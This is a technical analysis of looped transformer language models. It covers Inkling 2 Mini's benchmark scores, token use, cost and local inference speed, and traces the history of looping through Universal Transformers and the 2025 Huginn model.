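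Later passes can even do harm. Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, describes "latent overthinking", in which a looped model finds a correct intermediate result and then overwrites it with a noisy update. To prevent this, Liu adds a shortcut connection that keeps a running summary of earlier passes and learns how much of each new update to accept. With it, a model of only 7 million parameters reached 97.9% on a set of very hard sudokus and kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. A small sudoku solver is very different from a 26-billion-parameter language model, but the result shows that gains can continue beyond a few passes if the model can preserve its earlier results.

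Thinking Machines reports that the variable-loop model also kept improving up to ten passes on a benchmark of serial reasoning, where each step depends on the result of the one before. The model was trained with at most five passes. At ten passes, a token goes through 12 + 10 × 12 = 132 layers and uses about 12.4 billion weight activations.

Passes six to ten help only if the core can usefully process vectors that have already been through it more times than in training. It could do this if it has learned a general step, such as looking up the next person in a chain of debts, that works from any point in the chain. In the earlier example of the twenty debtors, a core that does two lookups per pass could follow ten debts in five passes and twenty in ten.

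The serial-reasoning scores kept rising after three passes, so the later passes are probably still useful. If every vector had settled by then, or if the later passes only repeated the earlier ones, these scores would have levelled off as the coding scores did. The coding tasks probably need less depth per token. A coding agent can write down an intermediate result and continue from it, so most of its steps are spread across the text it writes. Once each token has enough depth for the next small step, more passes may add little.

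More passes could still save compute on tasks where the score has levelled off, because the lab found that the model's chain of thought got shorter with more loops. Going from three passes to five raises the compute per token by 37%, so the model would have to write at least 27% fewer tokens to use less compute overall.

### Long prompts

Thinking Machines reports that scores on long-context benchmarks such as GraphWalks BFS and MRCR v2 also rose with the number of passes. In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links of a large network, and the model must find the points a given number of links away from a starting point. In MRCR, the prompt is a long conversation with several nearly identical requests, and the model must return the answer to a particular one, such as the second of four poems on the same subject.

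GraphWalks resembles the debtor example because each search for a point's neighbours depends on the one before. Each pass lets the model do more of these searches in sequence. MRCR needs fewer steps, but the model still has to find the matching requests, put them in order and then copy the right answer.

Extra passes would be especially useful here if the variable-loop model keeps the first Inkling's pattern, in which only one layer in six attends to the whole context. Each token would then attend to the whole prompt four times with one pass, eight times with three and twelve times with five. In an ordinary model of this depth where every layer attends to the whole context, each token would already do so 24 times, so looping might improve that model's long-context scores less.

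This may also be why BrowseComp keeps improving up to five passes. The lab ran it without context management, so no program shortened the history during the search. Pages and failed searches pile up in the prompt, and the model has to find the relevant ones again. This explanation is only a guess, but the lab could test it by checking whether the fourth and fifth passes help more on questions with longer searches.

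### Why more passes don't add facts

More passes did not improve the variable-loop model's scores on AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, which test factual knowledge in text, or on SimpleVQA and WorldVQA, which use questions about images. The Mini's score on AA-Omniscience is in line with those of other models its size, which suggests that training with a loop doesn't let a model store noticeably more facts either.

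The size of a model's file limits how much it can store. The Mini takes up about 20GB, or 160 billion bits, which must hold everything it has learned about the world as well as its grammar and coding skills. A second or third pass through a layer can use the same bits in new ways, but it can't supply a date that training never stored, or stored too weakly to recover.

Extra passes can help a model combine facts it already stores. For example, a model might be asked which language people speak in the country whose capital is Oslo. Suppose layer 15 can supply "Norway" for "Oslo", and layer 9 can supply "Norwegian" for "Norway". In a single pass, layer 9 has already run by the time layer 15 produces "Norway", so the model can't use the second fact without first writing down "Norway". On a second pass, the vector that enters layer 9 already contains "Norway", so layer 9 can supply "Norwegian".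 An unlooped model could do this in one pass only if it also stored the second fact in a layer after 15.

Benchmarks such as SimpleQA Verified mostly test recall of single facts, which extra passes can do little to improve. The flat scores therefore don't show that looping is useless for questions about the world. A better test of how passes and stored knowledge work together would use questions that combine two or three well-known facts, with the model answering without writing any reasoning.

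More passes also make the model much better at looking up what it doesn't know. On BrowseComp, where it has to find the facts itself, its score more than doubles between one pass and three. A user with an internet connection may therefore get better factual answers from more passes, because the model searches better, but offline it can only draw on what is stored in its 20GB.

### One pass is not an ordinary model

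The variable-loop model scores 0.7% on DeepSWE with one pass and 47.4% with three. It was trained to use its loop and may do badly without it for that reason alone, so its one-pass scores are not a reliable estimate of how an ordinary 24-layer model would perform.

When a model trains with several passes, the loss usually depends only on the output after the last one. Training can therefore produce a first pass that leaves part of the computation to the second. If the software stops after one pass, the coda receives a vector that is only partly processed. An ordinary 24-layer model doesn't have this problem because it is trained to complete the computation in a single pass.

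Training at varying depths reduces the mismatch but leaves less training at each depth. Huginn, a looped model from 2025, draws the number of passes for each training example from a broad probability distribution, called the depth prior, which dilutes the training signal at the depth the developer cares about. Ma instead lets the model learn the prior from feedback on its predictions, which improved predictions in models of 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters. If the variable-loop model divided its training among one to five passes, it trained with a single pass only part of the time, whereas an ordinary model would have done so on every token. It is also unclear how often the model used one pass during reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their behaviour as coding agents.

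These effects all make the one-pass score lower than an ordinary model's would be. Another effect could raise it, because weights that serve several passes may learn more general operations, some of which could also help in a single pass. The effects that lower the score are probably larger, given how far DeepSWE falls, but the table doesn't measure them separately.

The factual tests count against the most extreme version of the objection, that the model is broken at one pass. If the vector that reached the coda were unusable, factual recall would suffer too, yet the factual scores don't rise with more passes. OmniDocBench, which tests how well the model reads documents, is already at 86.6% with one pass. Still, a model could recall facts normally on its first pass but depend on later passes for reasoning. Its reasoning scores at one pass would then be much worse than an ordinary model's.

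The unlooped comparison also suggests that an ordinary model would score higher than the one-pass column shows. The lab's unlooped version could match the looped one by using 2.4 times the compute. A model that solves 0.7% of DeepSWE's tasks seems unlikely to reach 47% by writing about four times as much. If the lab made its comparison on agentic coding, the unlooped version must have started well above 0.7%. If it used an easier benchmark, this argument fails, because the unlooped version could match the looped one there and still score only 0.7% on DeepSWE.

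The direct test would be to train the unlooped version on the same data with the same number of experts, then score it on the same benchmarks without extra compute. Since the variable-loop model's weights are public, outsiders can also run a test that needs less compute, by training that model a little further with the loop fixed at one pass. If its DeepSWE score quickly rose from 0.7% to 20% or 30%, much of the gap would come from too little training with a single pass. If the score barely moved after a reasonable amount of training, the missing passes themselves would be the more likely cause.

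## Inkling 2 Mini against other models: scores, tokens, speed and cost

Inkling 2 Mini's closest rival is Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that stores almost the same number of weights. Qwen is a dense model, so every token uses all 27 billion weights, five times the Mini's 5.4 billion weight activations. The two models score about the same overall. The Mini writes more tokens than Qwen but is cheaper and faster because each token takes much less computation.

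### The lab's own comparisons

Thinking Machines reports that the Mini leads every open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on DeepSWE v1.1, with 48.2%, and on the Vals Index v2.2, a combined score from the evaluation company Vals AI, with 46.5%. On some other coding benchmarks it is behind only Qwen3.8-27B. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) copies out eight rows of the lab's launch table:

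| Benchmark | Inkling 2 Mini (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe Code Bench v1.1 | 77.9 | 64.9 | +13.0 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 48.2 | 42.2 | +6.0 |
| MCP Atlas | 82.7 | 77.3 | +5.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 77.9 | 73.8 | +4.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 70.0 | +3.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2 | 77.8 | +1.4 |
| Terminal Bench v2.1 | 71.6 | 73.0 | −1.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 41.8 | 48.2 | −6.4 |

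Some of these leads are small. The 1.4-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, amounts to seven tasks, and the 4.1-point lead on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, which has 51, amounts to about two.

Qwen leads the Mini on command-line terminal work, workflow automation and EnterpriseOps-Gym. It also leads on MultiChallenge, which tests conversations over several turns, and ComplexConstraints, which tests instructions with many conditions. The Mini scores 50.0% on MultiChallenge and 33.4% on ComplexConstraints. Botmonster Tech argues that these weaknesses matter for coding too, because an agent's session is one long conversation with many rules about files, tests and style.

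The lab notes beneath its coding charts that "Evaluation setups vary by model". A coding score depends partly on the agent software that lets the model read files, run commands and try again, and on limits such as the time allowed. Differences in setup could therefore explain some of the gap between the Mini and Qwen, but the lab's comparison can't show how much.

According to Botmonster Tech, the first independent test of practical coding work ranked the Mini below Qwen because the Mini read the code but didn't edit any files. Other early users reported the same problem. A few reports don't outweigh benchmarks with hundreds of tasks, and the cause may be a poor fit between the model and a particular agent program. Still, anyone planning to use the Mini for coding has good reason to check for this first.

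The Mini also tied with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 on CyberBench, a security test, but this result is a poor measure of ability because frontier models refuse many security tasks and score zero on them. Small models such as Claude Haiku also beat Opus on it.

### Artificial Analysis's measurements

Artificial Analysis tests models itself and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. The Mini scores 20 on the index, level with Qwen3.8 27B at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and with Nanbeige4.3-33B. This tie is consistent with the Mini's lead on most of the lab's coding benchmarks, because the index covers more than coding.

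Artificial Analysis has changed its index since August, when the same Qwen model scored 52 (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026). Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so a score of 20 may look low to readers who remember the old index.

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives November figures for Inkling 2 Small, which is larger than the Mini, and for several other models. The table combines these figures with those from the company's article on the Mini.

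| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | 152,000 | $0.59 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (xhigh) | 20 | 110,000 | $3.53 | 38.2 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 20 | 158,000 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | 28 | – | $0.15 | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 150,000 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 31 | 99,000 | – | – |
| Inkling-Small (July 2026) | 13 | 37,000 | – | – |

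### Fewer tokens than what?

According to Thinking Machines, looping lets the Mini "reach the right answer with fewer tokens". The lab doesn't specify the comparison in that sentence, and the answer depends on it:

| Comparison | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-loop model, more passes against fewer | Thinking Machines | Shorter chain of thought with more passes |
| Looped version against unlooped version | Constantin | Less run-time compute when looped, no token counts |
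| Mini against Qwen3.8 27B, same score | Artificial Analysis | 38% more tokens |
| Mini against Nanbeige4.3-33B, same score | Artificial Analysis | 4% fewer tokens |
| Mini against Inkling 2 Small, 11 points higher | Artificial Analysis | About the same number |

The claim holds for the variable-loop model, where only the number of passes changes. The comparison with the unlooped version is also consistent with the claim if that version used its extra compute to generate more tokens. Neither comparison shows that the Mini generates fewer tokens than models from other developers, and Qwen reaches the same score with fewer tokens than the Mini.

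The loop can reduce the Mini's token use even though the Mini still uses more tokens than Qwen, because training also affects how much a model writes. For example, if the Mini would need 250,000 tokens per task without its loop, the loop could cut nearly 100,000 of them and still leave the Mini well above Qwen's 110,000.

The lab's other models suggest that its training produces long outputs. According to TrustList, the Mini is the first looped model the company has released, so Inkling 2 Small has no loop. Yet Small's outputs are about as long as the Mini's, and four times as long as those of the first-generation Inkling-Small. Much of the second generation's ability seems to come from training it to reason at greater length.

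Local Model Watch's *ukisaiがSwift Inkling 2 MiniのMLX版を公開* (2026) describes Swift Inkling 2 Mini, a variant of the Mini that an outside developer, ukisai, designed to use fewer thinking tokens.

### Price and time

Output accounts for little of the Mini's cost per task, which is about a sixth of Qwen's. Artificial Analysis used the lab's own prices, which are $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.015 per million input tokens reused from the cache and $0.50 per million output tokens. At these prices, 152,000 output tokens cost under 8 cents, so the other 51 cents or so, about 87% of the total, must be for input.

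An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, so input tokens add up quickly. Fifty-one cents would buy 3.4 million input tokens if none were cached, or 34 million if all were. Halving the Mini's output would directly save less than 4 cents per task, though it would also shorten the history and so reduce the input.

OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Luna scores eight points higher than the Mini at about a quarter of the cost. Luna is the better choice for someone who only wants the best result from a hosted model for little money. The Mini's advantage is that people can download it, change it and use it offline. We can't tell from these prices which model needs less computation, because sellers can set prices well above or below their costs.

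The Mini is also about four times as fast per task as Qwen, taking 9.0 minutes compared with 38.2. It writes 152,000 tokens in that time, and Qwen writes 110,000. If each model wrote continuously in a single stream, the Mini would produce 281 tokens a second and Qwen 48. These times come from hosted services, which can use much faster machines than a laptop, and they depend on how each service runs its model.

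### How much less compute?

Artificial Analysis reports that the Mini uses about 2.8 times less compute than Qwen and about 5 times less than Nanbeige4.3-33B. It measures compute as active parameters multiplied by tokens, but its own published figures give larger differences:

Inkling 2 Mini: 5.4 billion × 152,000 ≈ 0.82 × 10¹⁵

Qwen3.8 27B: 27 billion × 110,000 ≈ 2.97 × 10¹⁵, or 3.6 times as much

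Nanbeige4.3-33B: 33 billion × 158,000 ≈ 5.21 × 10¹⁵, or 6.4 times as much

Rounding can't explain the gap between the ratio of 3.6 calculated from the published numbers and Artificial Analysis's own figure of 2.8. Both calculated ratios are about 1.3 times the published ones, which suggests that the difference lies in the figure for the Mini. If Artificial Analysis had used about 7 billion active parameters for the Mini instead of 5.4 billion, both ratios would be close to the published ones. Or its token count for this measure may include some of the input. The article doesn't give enough detail to tell.

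Neither ratio fully measures compute, because both leave out the work of processing input and of comparing queries with keys. Even if 99% of the Mini's input came from the cache, its cost per task implies about 310,000 new input tokens, twice as many as it writes.

### The speed ceiling on a laptop

Because fetching weights takes so much of the time, the speed of a laptop's memory, or its bandwidth, limits how fast the laptop can generate single tokens:

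tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / bytes read per token

In its speed comparison, Thinking Machines assumes a bandwidth of 614GB per second and two bytes per weight. The Mini's 5.4 billion weight activations then take 10.8GB of reads per token:

Inkling 2 Mini: 614 / (5.4 × 2) ≈ 57 tokens per second

Qwen3.8-27B: 614 / (27 × 2) ≈ 11 tokens per second

If the Mini ran each layer only once, its 3.4 billion active parameters would allow about 90 tokens a second. Looping lowers that maximum speed by more than a third, but the Mini's maximum is still five times Qwen's. For tasks as long as those in the index, writing the output at these speeds would take the Mini about 45 minutes and Qwen about 2 hours 40 minutes. The Mini would finish only 3.6 times as fast because it writes more tokens than Qwen.

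Two bytes per weight is an equal basis for comparison, but few people would run either model that way on a laptop, since each would take up more than 52GB, too much for the 48GB MacBook in the lab's demonstration. Based on the weight counts worked out earlier, the Mini in its shipped format reads an estimated 4.8 to 5.9GB per token, which raises its ceiling to between 105 and 130 tokens a second. A version of Qwen with 4.5 bits per weight would read about 15GB per token and have a ceiling of about 40. The Mini's lead falls to about three times because many of the weights it uses for every token, including those in attention, remain at 16 bits.

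### Speeds people have measured

RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) collects speeds from people running the model on their own machines, ranging from far below to far above 57 tokens a second. The table also includes speeds from RigBase's *Apple M3 Max 40-core 128GB (oMLX oQ4e + MTP)* (2026) and Botmonster Tech. The results come from different compressed versions of the model and different context lengths, so they can't be used to rank the machines.

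| Machine | Software | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac mini, M5 Pro, 64GB | llama.cpp, no drafting | 30 | RigBase |
| Apple M3 Max, 128GB | oMLX, with drafting | 60–75 | RigBase |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 96GB | oMLX, with drafting | 83 | RigBase |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max, 48GB | EXO Labs' own engine | 125 (company's claim) | RigBase |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 96GB | EXO Labs' own engine | 210 (company's claim) | RigBase |
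| Two Nvidia RTX 3090 cards | llama.cpp | 50 | Botmonster Tech |
| Two Nvidia RTX 3090 cards | modified vLLM | 183–328 | Botmonster Tech |

Software accounts for much of the spread in speed. On two RTX 3090 cards, a modified version of vLLM was roughly four to six times as fast as llama.cpp. EXO Labs, which worked with Thinking Machines to run the Mini on Apple machines, reported 30 tokens a second after three hours of work and 210 a day later. RigBase could not find what compression or context length EXO used, so other people can't yet check the figures under the same conditions.

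A longer context also slows the model, which has to read more keys and values for each new token. On the M5 Ultra in the RigBase listing, speed fell from 83 tokens a second with a 4,000-token context to 56 with 32,000. The ceiling is calculated from the weights alone, so it doesn't include this slowdown.

### What the drafter adds

The Mini's drafting network, called DSpark, can take the model past the ceiling, because tokens that the model checks together share weight reads. In *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10* (Anand, 2026), the drafter proposes seven tokens and the main model checks them all in one run. The software keeps the proposals before the first one the main model rejects and adds one token from the main model, so each step produces between one and eight tokens. Anand measured 101 tokens a second this way on a GB10, the Nvidia chip in the DGX Spark desktop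 computer.

If each proposal has the same chance p of passing, the average number of tokens per step is

1 + p + p² + … + p⁷ = (1 − p⁸) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.8 this is about 4.2, and at p = 0.5 it is about 2. The drafter should do better on predictable text, such as routine code, than on text with many plausible next words.

The speed-up is smaller than these numbers because a mixture-of-experts model reads more weights when it checks several tokens together. If eight tokens each chose their eight experts independently, they would use about 52 of a layer's 128 experts, and the main model would read about three times as much data per step as for a single token. Keeping 4.2 tokens per step would then make generation only about 1.4 times as fast, and keeping two would make it slower than without drafting. Neighbouring tokens probably share more experts than this, so the model should read less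 data than this estimate. A dense model such as Qwen reads the same weights however many tokens it checks, so drafting could narrow the Mini's lead.

vLLM (2026) tested DSpark and four other drafting methods on other models, using AMD chips, and found that the benefit depended on the model, the workload, the number of proposed tokens and how many of them the main model accepted. Drafting preserves the main model's output behaviour, so a bad drafter wastes time but shouldn't make the answers worse.

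### Long tasks on a laptop

Memory is the easier requirement to meet. For machines with too little memory to run the shipped model, Unsloth recommends a 17.6GB version whose top next-token prediction matches the full-precision version's 98.0% of the time.

Speed is more of a problem for long tasks. In the lab's demonstration, the model built a flight simulator on an M5 Pro laptop in a few minutes. At the 30 tokens a second measured on an M5 Pro without drafting, the model would generate about 9,000 tokens in five minutes, or 6% of the 152,000 it outputs for an average task on the Artificial Analysis index. Generating all 152,000 would take about 84 minutes, plus the time to read prompts and run tools. At EXO's claimed 125 tokens a second, it would take about 20 minutes.

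A laptop can generate more tokens per second in total by handling several requests at once, because the requests share some of the weight reads. Anand measured 196 tokens a second across four simultaneous requests on the GB10, nearly twice the speed of a single request, though each of the four ran at about half speed. Constantin reports that in another of the lab's demonstrations, one offline MacBook ran all 20 villagers of a simulated town, and the same effect may have helped there.

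## Huginn, a 2025 model that repeats a middle block, and its forerunners

Looped transformers date back to 2018, a year after the transformer itself, but for years researchers used them mainly in small models. In 2025, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues presented Huginn in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It was the first looped language model with billions of weights and hundreds of billions of training tokens. Like Inkling 2 Mini, it has a prelude, a looped core and a coda.

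### Repeating one layer

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the transformer's stack of different layers with one layer that runs several times. Ordinary transformers failed at some very simple tasks, such as copying a string, when the string was longer than any in training. The team expected a model that repeats one step to learn such tasks more easily. At each step, the Universal Transformer also adds a signal to every token's vector that encodes the token's position and the step number, so the layer can process each pass differently.

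The gain was largest on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories. When one model was trained on all 20 kinds, using the larger of two training sets, an ordinary transformer got 22.1% of the answers wrong and the Universal Transformer got 0.47% wrong. The ordinary transformer overfitted at every size tested, so its poor fit to a small dataset may explain some of the gap. The gap was smaller on a grammar test that involved choosing the verb that agrees with its subject, where the ordinary transformer got 96.2% correct and the Universal Transformer got 99.2%.

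A second version let each token have its own number of steps. It used adaptive computation time, a method that Graves had devised in 2016 for recurrent neural networks. After each step, the model estimates the probability that a token needs no more work. In the baseline algorithm of *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024), the output is a mixture of the vectors from all the steps:

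α_l = α̂_l × (1 − α̂_1) × … × (1 − α̂_(l−1))

output = Σ_l α_l × h_l

where α̂_l is the chance that a token stops at step l if it hasn't stopped before, and h_l is its vector at that step. If the chances are 20%, 50% and 100% at the first three steps, the output is 20% of the first vector, 40% of the second and 40% of the third. Because the mixture changes smoothly with the probabilities, ordinary training can adjust them.

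Dehghani and colleagues found that tokens took an average of 2.3 steps when a bAbI question depended on one fact from the story, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. Learned halting, which Inkling 2 Mini doesn't have, lowered the error on bAbI but made translation slightly worse. It also saves less computation than the averages suggest, because the program copies a stopped token's vector forward until every other token has stopped, so the whole text takes as many steps as its slowest token.

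ALBERT, a compact 2019 version of Google's text-reading model BERT, saves storage by using one set of layer weights for its entire stack, and it always repeats that layer the same number of times. Deep equilibrium models, also from 2019, have no set number of passes. Instead, a numerical solver can find the block's fixed point without running the block step by step. Training then needs only the final vector, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of solver steps.

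### Why ordinary stacks stayed dominant

The most likely reason is that distinct layers predict text better than repeated ones for the same amount of computation. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained a 24-layer model with one billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. They compared it with stacks of 4, 6, 8 or 12 layers that looped until each token had passed through 24 layers. The looped models had worse perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) than the 24-layer model, but they beat the same short stacks run once.

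A developer with enough memory for 24 distinct layers therefore had little reason to run 12 layers twice instead. Looping would take just as much computation and give worse perplexity, the measure that most developers watched during pretraining. Most earlier research on looping also judged it by perplexity.

Saunshi and colleagues then tested the models on 19 tasks, which covered questions answered from memory, questions about a given text, maths word problems and basic reasoning exercises. The looped models lagged behind the full 24-layer model on memory but came much closer to it on reasoning, and sometimes beat it. Extra passes in the variable-loop model similarly help with coding and search but not with factual recall.

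The team also got some of this benefit without sharing weights, by training ordinary stacks of layers with a penalty that pushed the layers to resemble one another. These models reasoned better, and their perplexity was no worse. Someone with enough memory to store each layer separately might therefore prefer similar layers to identical ones.

### What a loop can compute

According to the online primer *Looped Transformers*, Giannou and colleagues showed in 2023 that a fixed set of transformer layers run in a loop can emulate a general-purpose computer, including branches, function calls and changes to memory. The prompt holds the program and its data, and the loop carries out the instructions. Giannou and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the result shows that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training on text would find them.

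A chain of pointers is a much smaller example. Suppose a list has the entries A→C, B→E, C→B, D→A and E→D, and the question is where you land after four steps from A. One layer can take the current letter as its query, find the entry with that label and copy the letter it points to:

z ← next(z)

Four passes take z from A to C, B, E and then D. The same rule is correct at every step, so the model loses nothing by using the same weights in all four passes. An ordinary stack has to learn the rule separately in each layer.

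There is also a faster method, called pointer doubling, in which all the entries work at the same time. After one pass, every entry knows where one step leads. On the next pass, entry A, which points to C, reads C's pointer and learns where two steps lead. Each further pass doubles the distance:

next_2n(i) = next_n(next_n(i))

| After pass | One link at a time: position reached from A | Doubling: entry A points to |
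|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C (1 step) |
| 2 | B | B (2 steps) |
| 3 | E | D (4 steps) |
| 4 | D | E (8 steps) |

Saunshi and colleagues tested chains of 32 steps in strings of 256 letters. At each step, the model had to go back to an earlier occurrence of the current letter and take the letter that followed it. A single layer run six times found the right letter 99.5% of the time. Following one link per pass would have covered only six steps, so the model must have used some kind of shortcut. Doubling the number of steps covered with each pass after the first would reach all 32, but the scores alone don't show which method the model learned.

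The earlier estimate that a 24-layer model could follow at most 24 debts therefore holds only if the model follows them one at a time. Doubling is easier in the letter strings because every link points to earlier text, which the token can attend to. In a list of debts in random order, an entry may point to a later line, which its tokens can't attend to.

Saunshi and colleagues ran two other tests of this kind, one on adding three-digit numbers and one on solving symbolic maths problems. The models had to answer without writing any working. The middle columns of the table compare a short stack run once with the same stack looped to full depth. All scores are percentages.

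| Task | Short stack | Run once | Looped | Full depth, distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers (depth 12) | 1 layer | 0.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Adding 32 numbers (depth 12) | 2 layers | 38.8 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Following 32 links (depth 6) | 1 layer | 49.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Following 32 links (depth 6) | 3 layers | 73.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Symbolic maths (depth 8) | 1 layer | 24.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
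| Symbolic maths (depth 8) | 4 layers | 71.3 | 71.6 | 73.2 |

On these tasks, depth matters far more than the number of weights. The exception is the last row, where four distinct layers already solve nearly everything that eight can, so looping them adds almost nothing. The models are also tiny, and each learned one artificial task in which a single rule applies at every step, which is the best case for a loop.

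Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can, in principle, reproduce T steps of written chain of thought in T passes. This matters for the safety question because the passes leave no text to read. For a model with three passes, though, the proof guarantees only three steps per token.

Loops also help models combine facts, as in the earlier example of Norway's language. Eyuboglu et al. studied this in *Towards Smaller Language Models via Layer Looping* for looped models with mixture of experts, the combination that the Mini uses. They proved that such a model needs a number of parameters proportional to T to store T facts and answer questions that chain q of them together. The best known construction for an ordinary transformer needs a number proportional to q × T, in effect a copy of the facts for each link in the chain. Nobody has proved that an ordinary transformer can't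 do better, but in experiments on artificial facts, the looped models reliably answered four-link questions over collections nine times as large as ordinary models of the same size could handle.

### How Huginn works

Huginn stores eight layers: two in the prelude, four in the looped core and two in the coda. With the same letters as before, and r for the number of passes,

e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

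s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)) for i = 1, …, r

y = C(s_r)

The looped vector, s, starts as random numbers unrelated to the text, so Huginn feeds the prelude's output, e, into the core at every pass. This is the input injection described earlier. The software joins the 5,280 numbers of s to the 5,280 numbers of e, and a matrix of about 56 million weights reduces the result to 5,280 again. Adding e to s worked just as well in small models, but joining them worked better in larger ones. A core that starts from e, as the Mini's presumably does, could work without injection.

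The random start is meant to make the final vector depend only on the text. If the core reaches the same result from many starting points, it has learned to move any vector towards the answer, and extra passes are less likely to do harm. Geiping and colleagues took both the random start and the injection from earlier work on small networks that learn algorithms. They also normalized the vector before and after each attention and feed-forward step. Several kinds of normalization worked in small models, but the large model couldn't train without this one.

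### Training with a random number of passes

During training, the software draws a new number of passes for each piece of text:

τ ~ Normal(log r̄ − σ²/2, σ), with σ = 0.5

r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1

The e in e^τ is the mathematical constant, and the average number of passes is r̄ + 1. About 60% of the draws fall below the average, and roughly one in twenty is more than twice the average. All the tokens in a piece of text get the same number of passes. Since the coda may run after almost any pass, the core can't follow a fixed schedule in which, say, the tenth pass always completes a computation started in the ninth.

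Training with long loops takes a lot of memory because the software normally stores the intermediate vectors of every pass to calculate the gradient. Huginn's training goes back through only the last eight passes, a method called truncated backpropagation. In the earlier formula, the gradient of a core weight was g₁ + g₂ + g₃, with one term per pass. For a text with 32 passes, Huginn's training keeps only g₂₅ to g₃₂. Memory use no longer depends on the number of passes. Computation in the core also falls by about half, from 32 + 2 × 32 = 96 units to 32 + 2 × 8 = 48, because the backward calculation for each pass takes twice as much computation as the forward one. The prelude is still trained at every update because its output enters the core during the last eight passes too.

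The team first tested small models on up to 10 billion tokens, then put its computing budget into one large run. The resulting model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing. Because the middle block repeats many times, training took nearly as much computation as it would for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens. A looped model has a practical advantage in such a run because the chips send one another fewer weights for the same amount of calculation.

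### Huginn's scores as the passes rise

With 32 passes, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, as many as in the variable-loop model at ten passes. The table gives the finished model's scores in percent. The average covers the five tests shown and three others, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and PIQA.

| Benchmark | 1 pass | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
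| Layer applications | 8 | 20 | 36 | 68 | 132 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 34.9 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 49.4 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |
| Average of eight tests | 36.3 | 46.5 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 59.1 |

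The average rises by 8.5 points from four passes to eight, by 3.4 from eight to sixteen and by 0.6 from sixteen to 32. Saunshi and colleagues had found that accuracy grows with the logarithm of depth, which would give about the same gain for each doubling. Huginn's scores follow an S-shaped curve instead, and harder tasks level off later. SciQ scores have nearly levelled off after eight passes, while MMLU scores stay close to chance (25%) until sixteen. The variable-loop model doesn't fit the logarithmic rule either. On average, it gained 23 points from one pass to three and 0.8 from three to five, whereas the rule predicts that the second gain would be more than half as large as the first.

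GSM8K is a set of school maths problems where the model writes out its working. Huginn scores 0% with one pass through its repeated block and 42% with 32 passes, by the more lenient of two scoring rules. Averaging the weights of the last 75 saved versions raised the score to 47% with 64 passes.

### Compared with ordinary models

Geiping and colleagues also trained an unlooped model with the same number of parameters on the first 180 billion tokens. The variable-loop model's published scores don't include a comparison with such an unlooped model.

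| Benchmark, after 180 billion tokens (%) | Huginn, 1 pass | Unlooped model | Huginn, 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 34.0 | 46.4 | 53.6 |
| HellaSwag | 29.2 | 37.3 | 48.8 |
| SciQ | 54.1 | 73.2 | 80.6 |
| GSM8K, with written working | 0.2 | 2.2 | 10.2 |
| Average of the eight tests above | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.9 |

The unlooped model scores well above Huginn at one pass. On the eight-test average, Huginn scores 11.7 points higher with 32 passes than with one, but only 4.6 points higher than the unlooped model. Treating Huginn's one-pass score as the unlooped model's would therefore make the benefit of looping look about two and a half times as large as it is.

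The same error is probably smaller for the variable-loop model. Huginn was rarely if ever trained with just one pass, and one pass takes it through only eight layers, starting from noise. The variable-loop model was trained on a much narrower range of passes, up to five, and one pass still takes it through 24 layers. Huginn is still good evidence for treating the variable-loop model's drop on DeepSWE as an upper limit on what the loop adds.

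Huginn's average score with 32 passes rose by ten points between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, while its one-pass average slipped from 37.1% to 36.3%. The additional training therefore helped only when the model made repeated passes.

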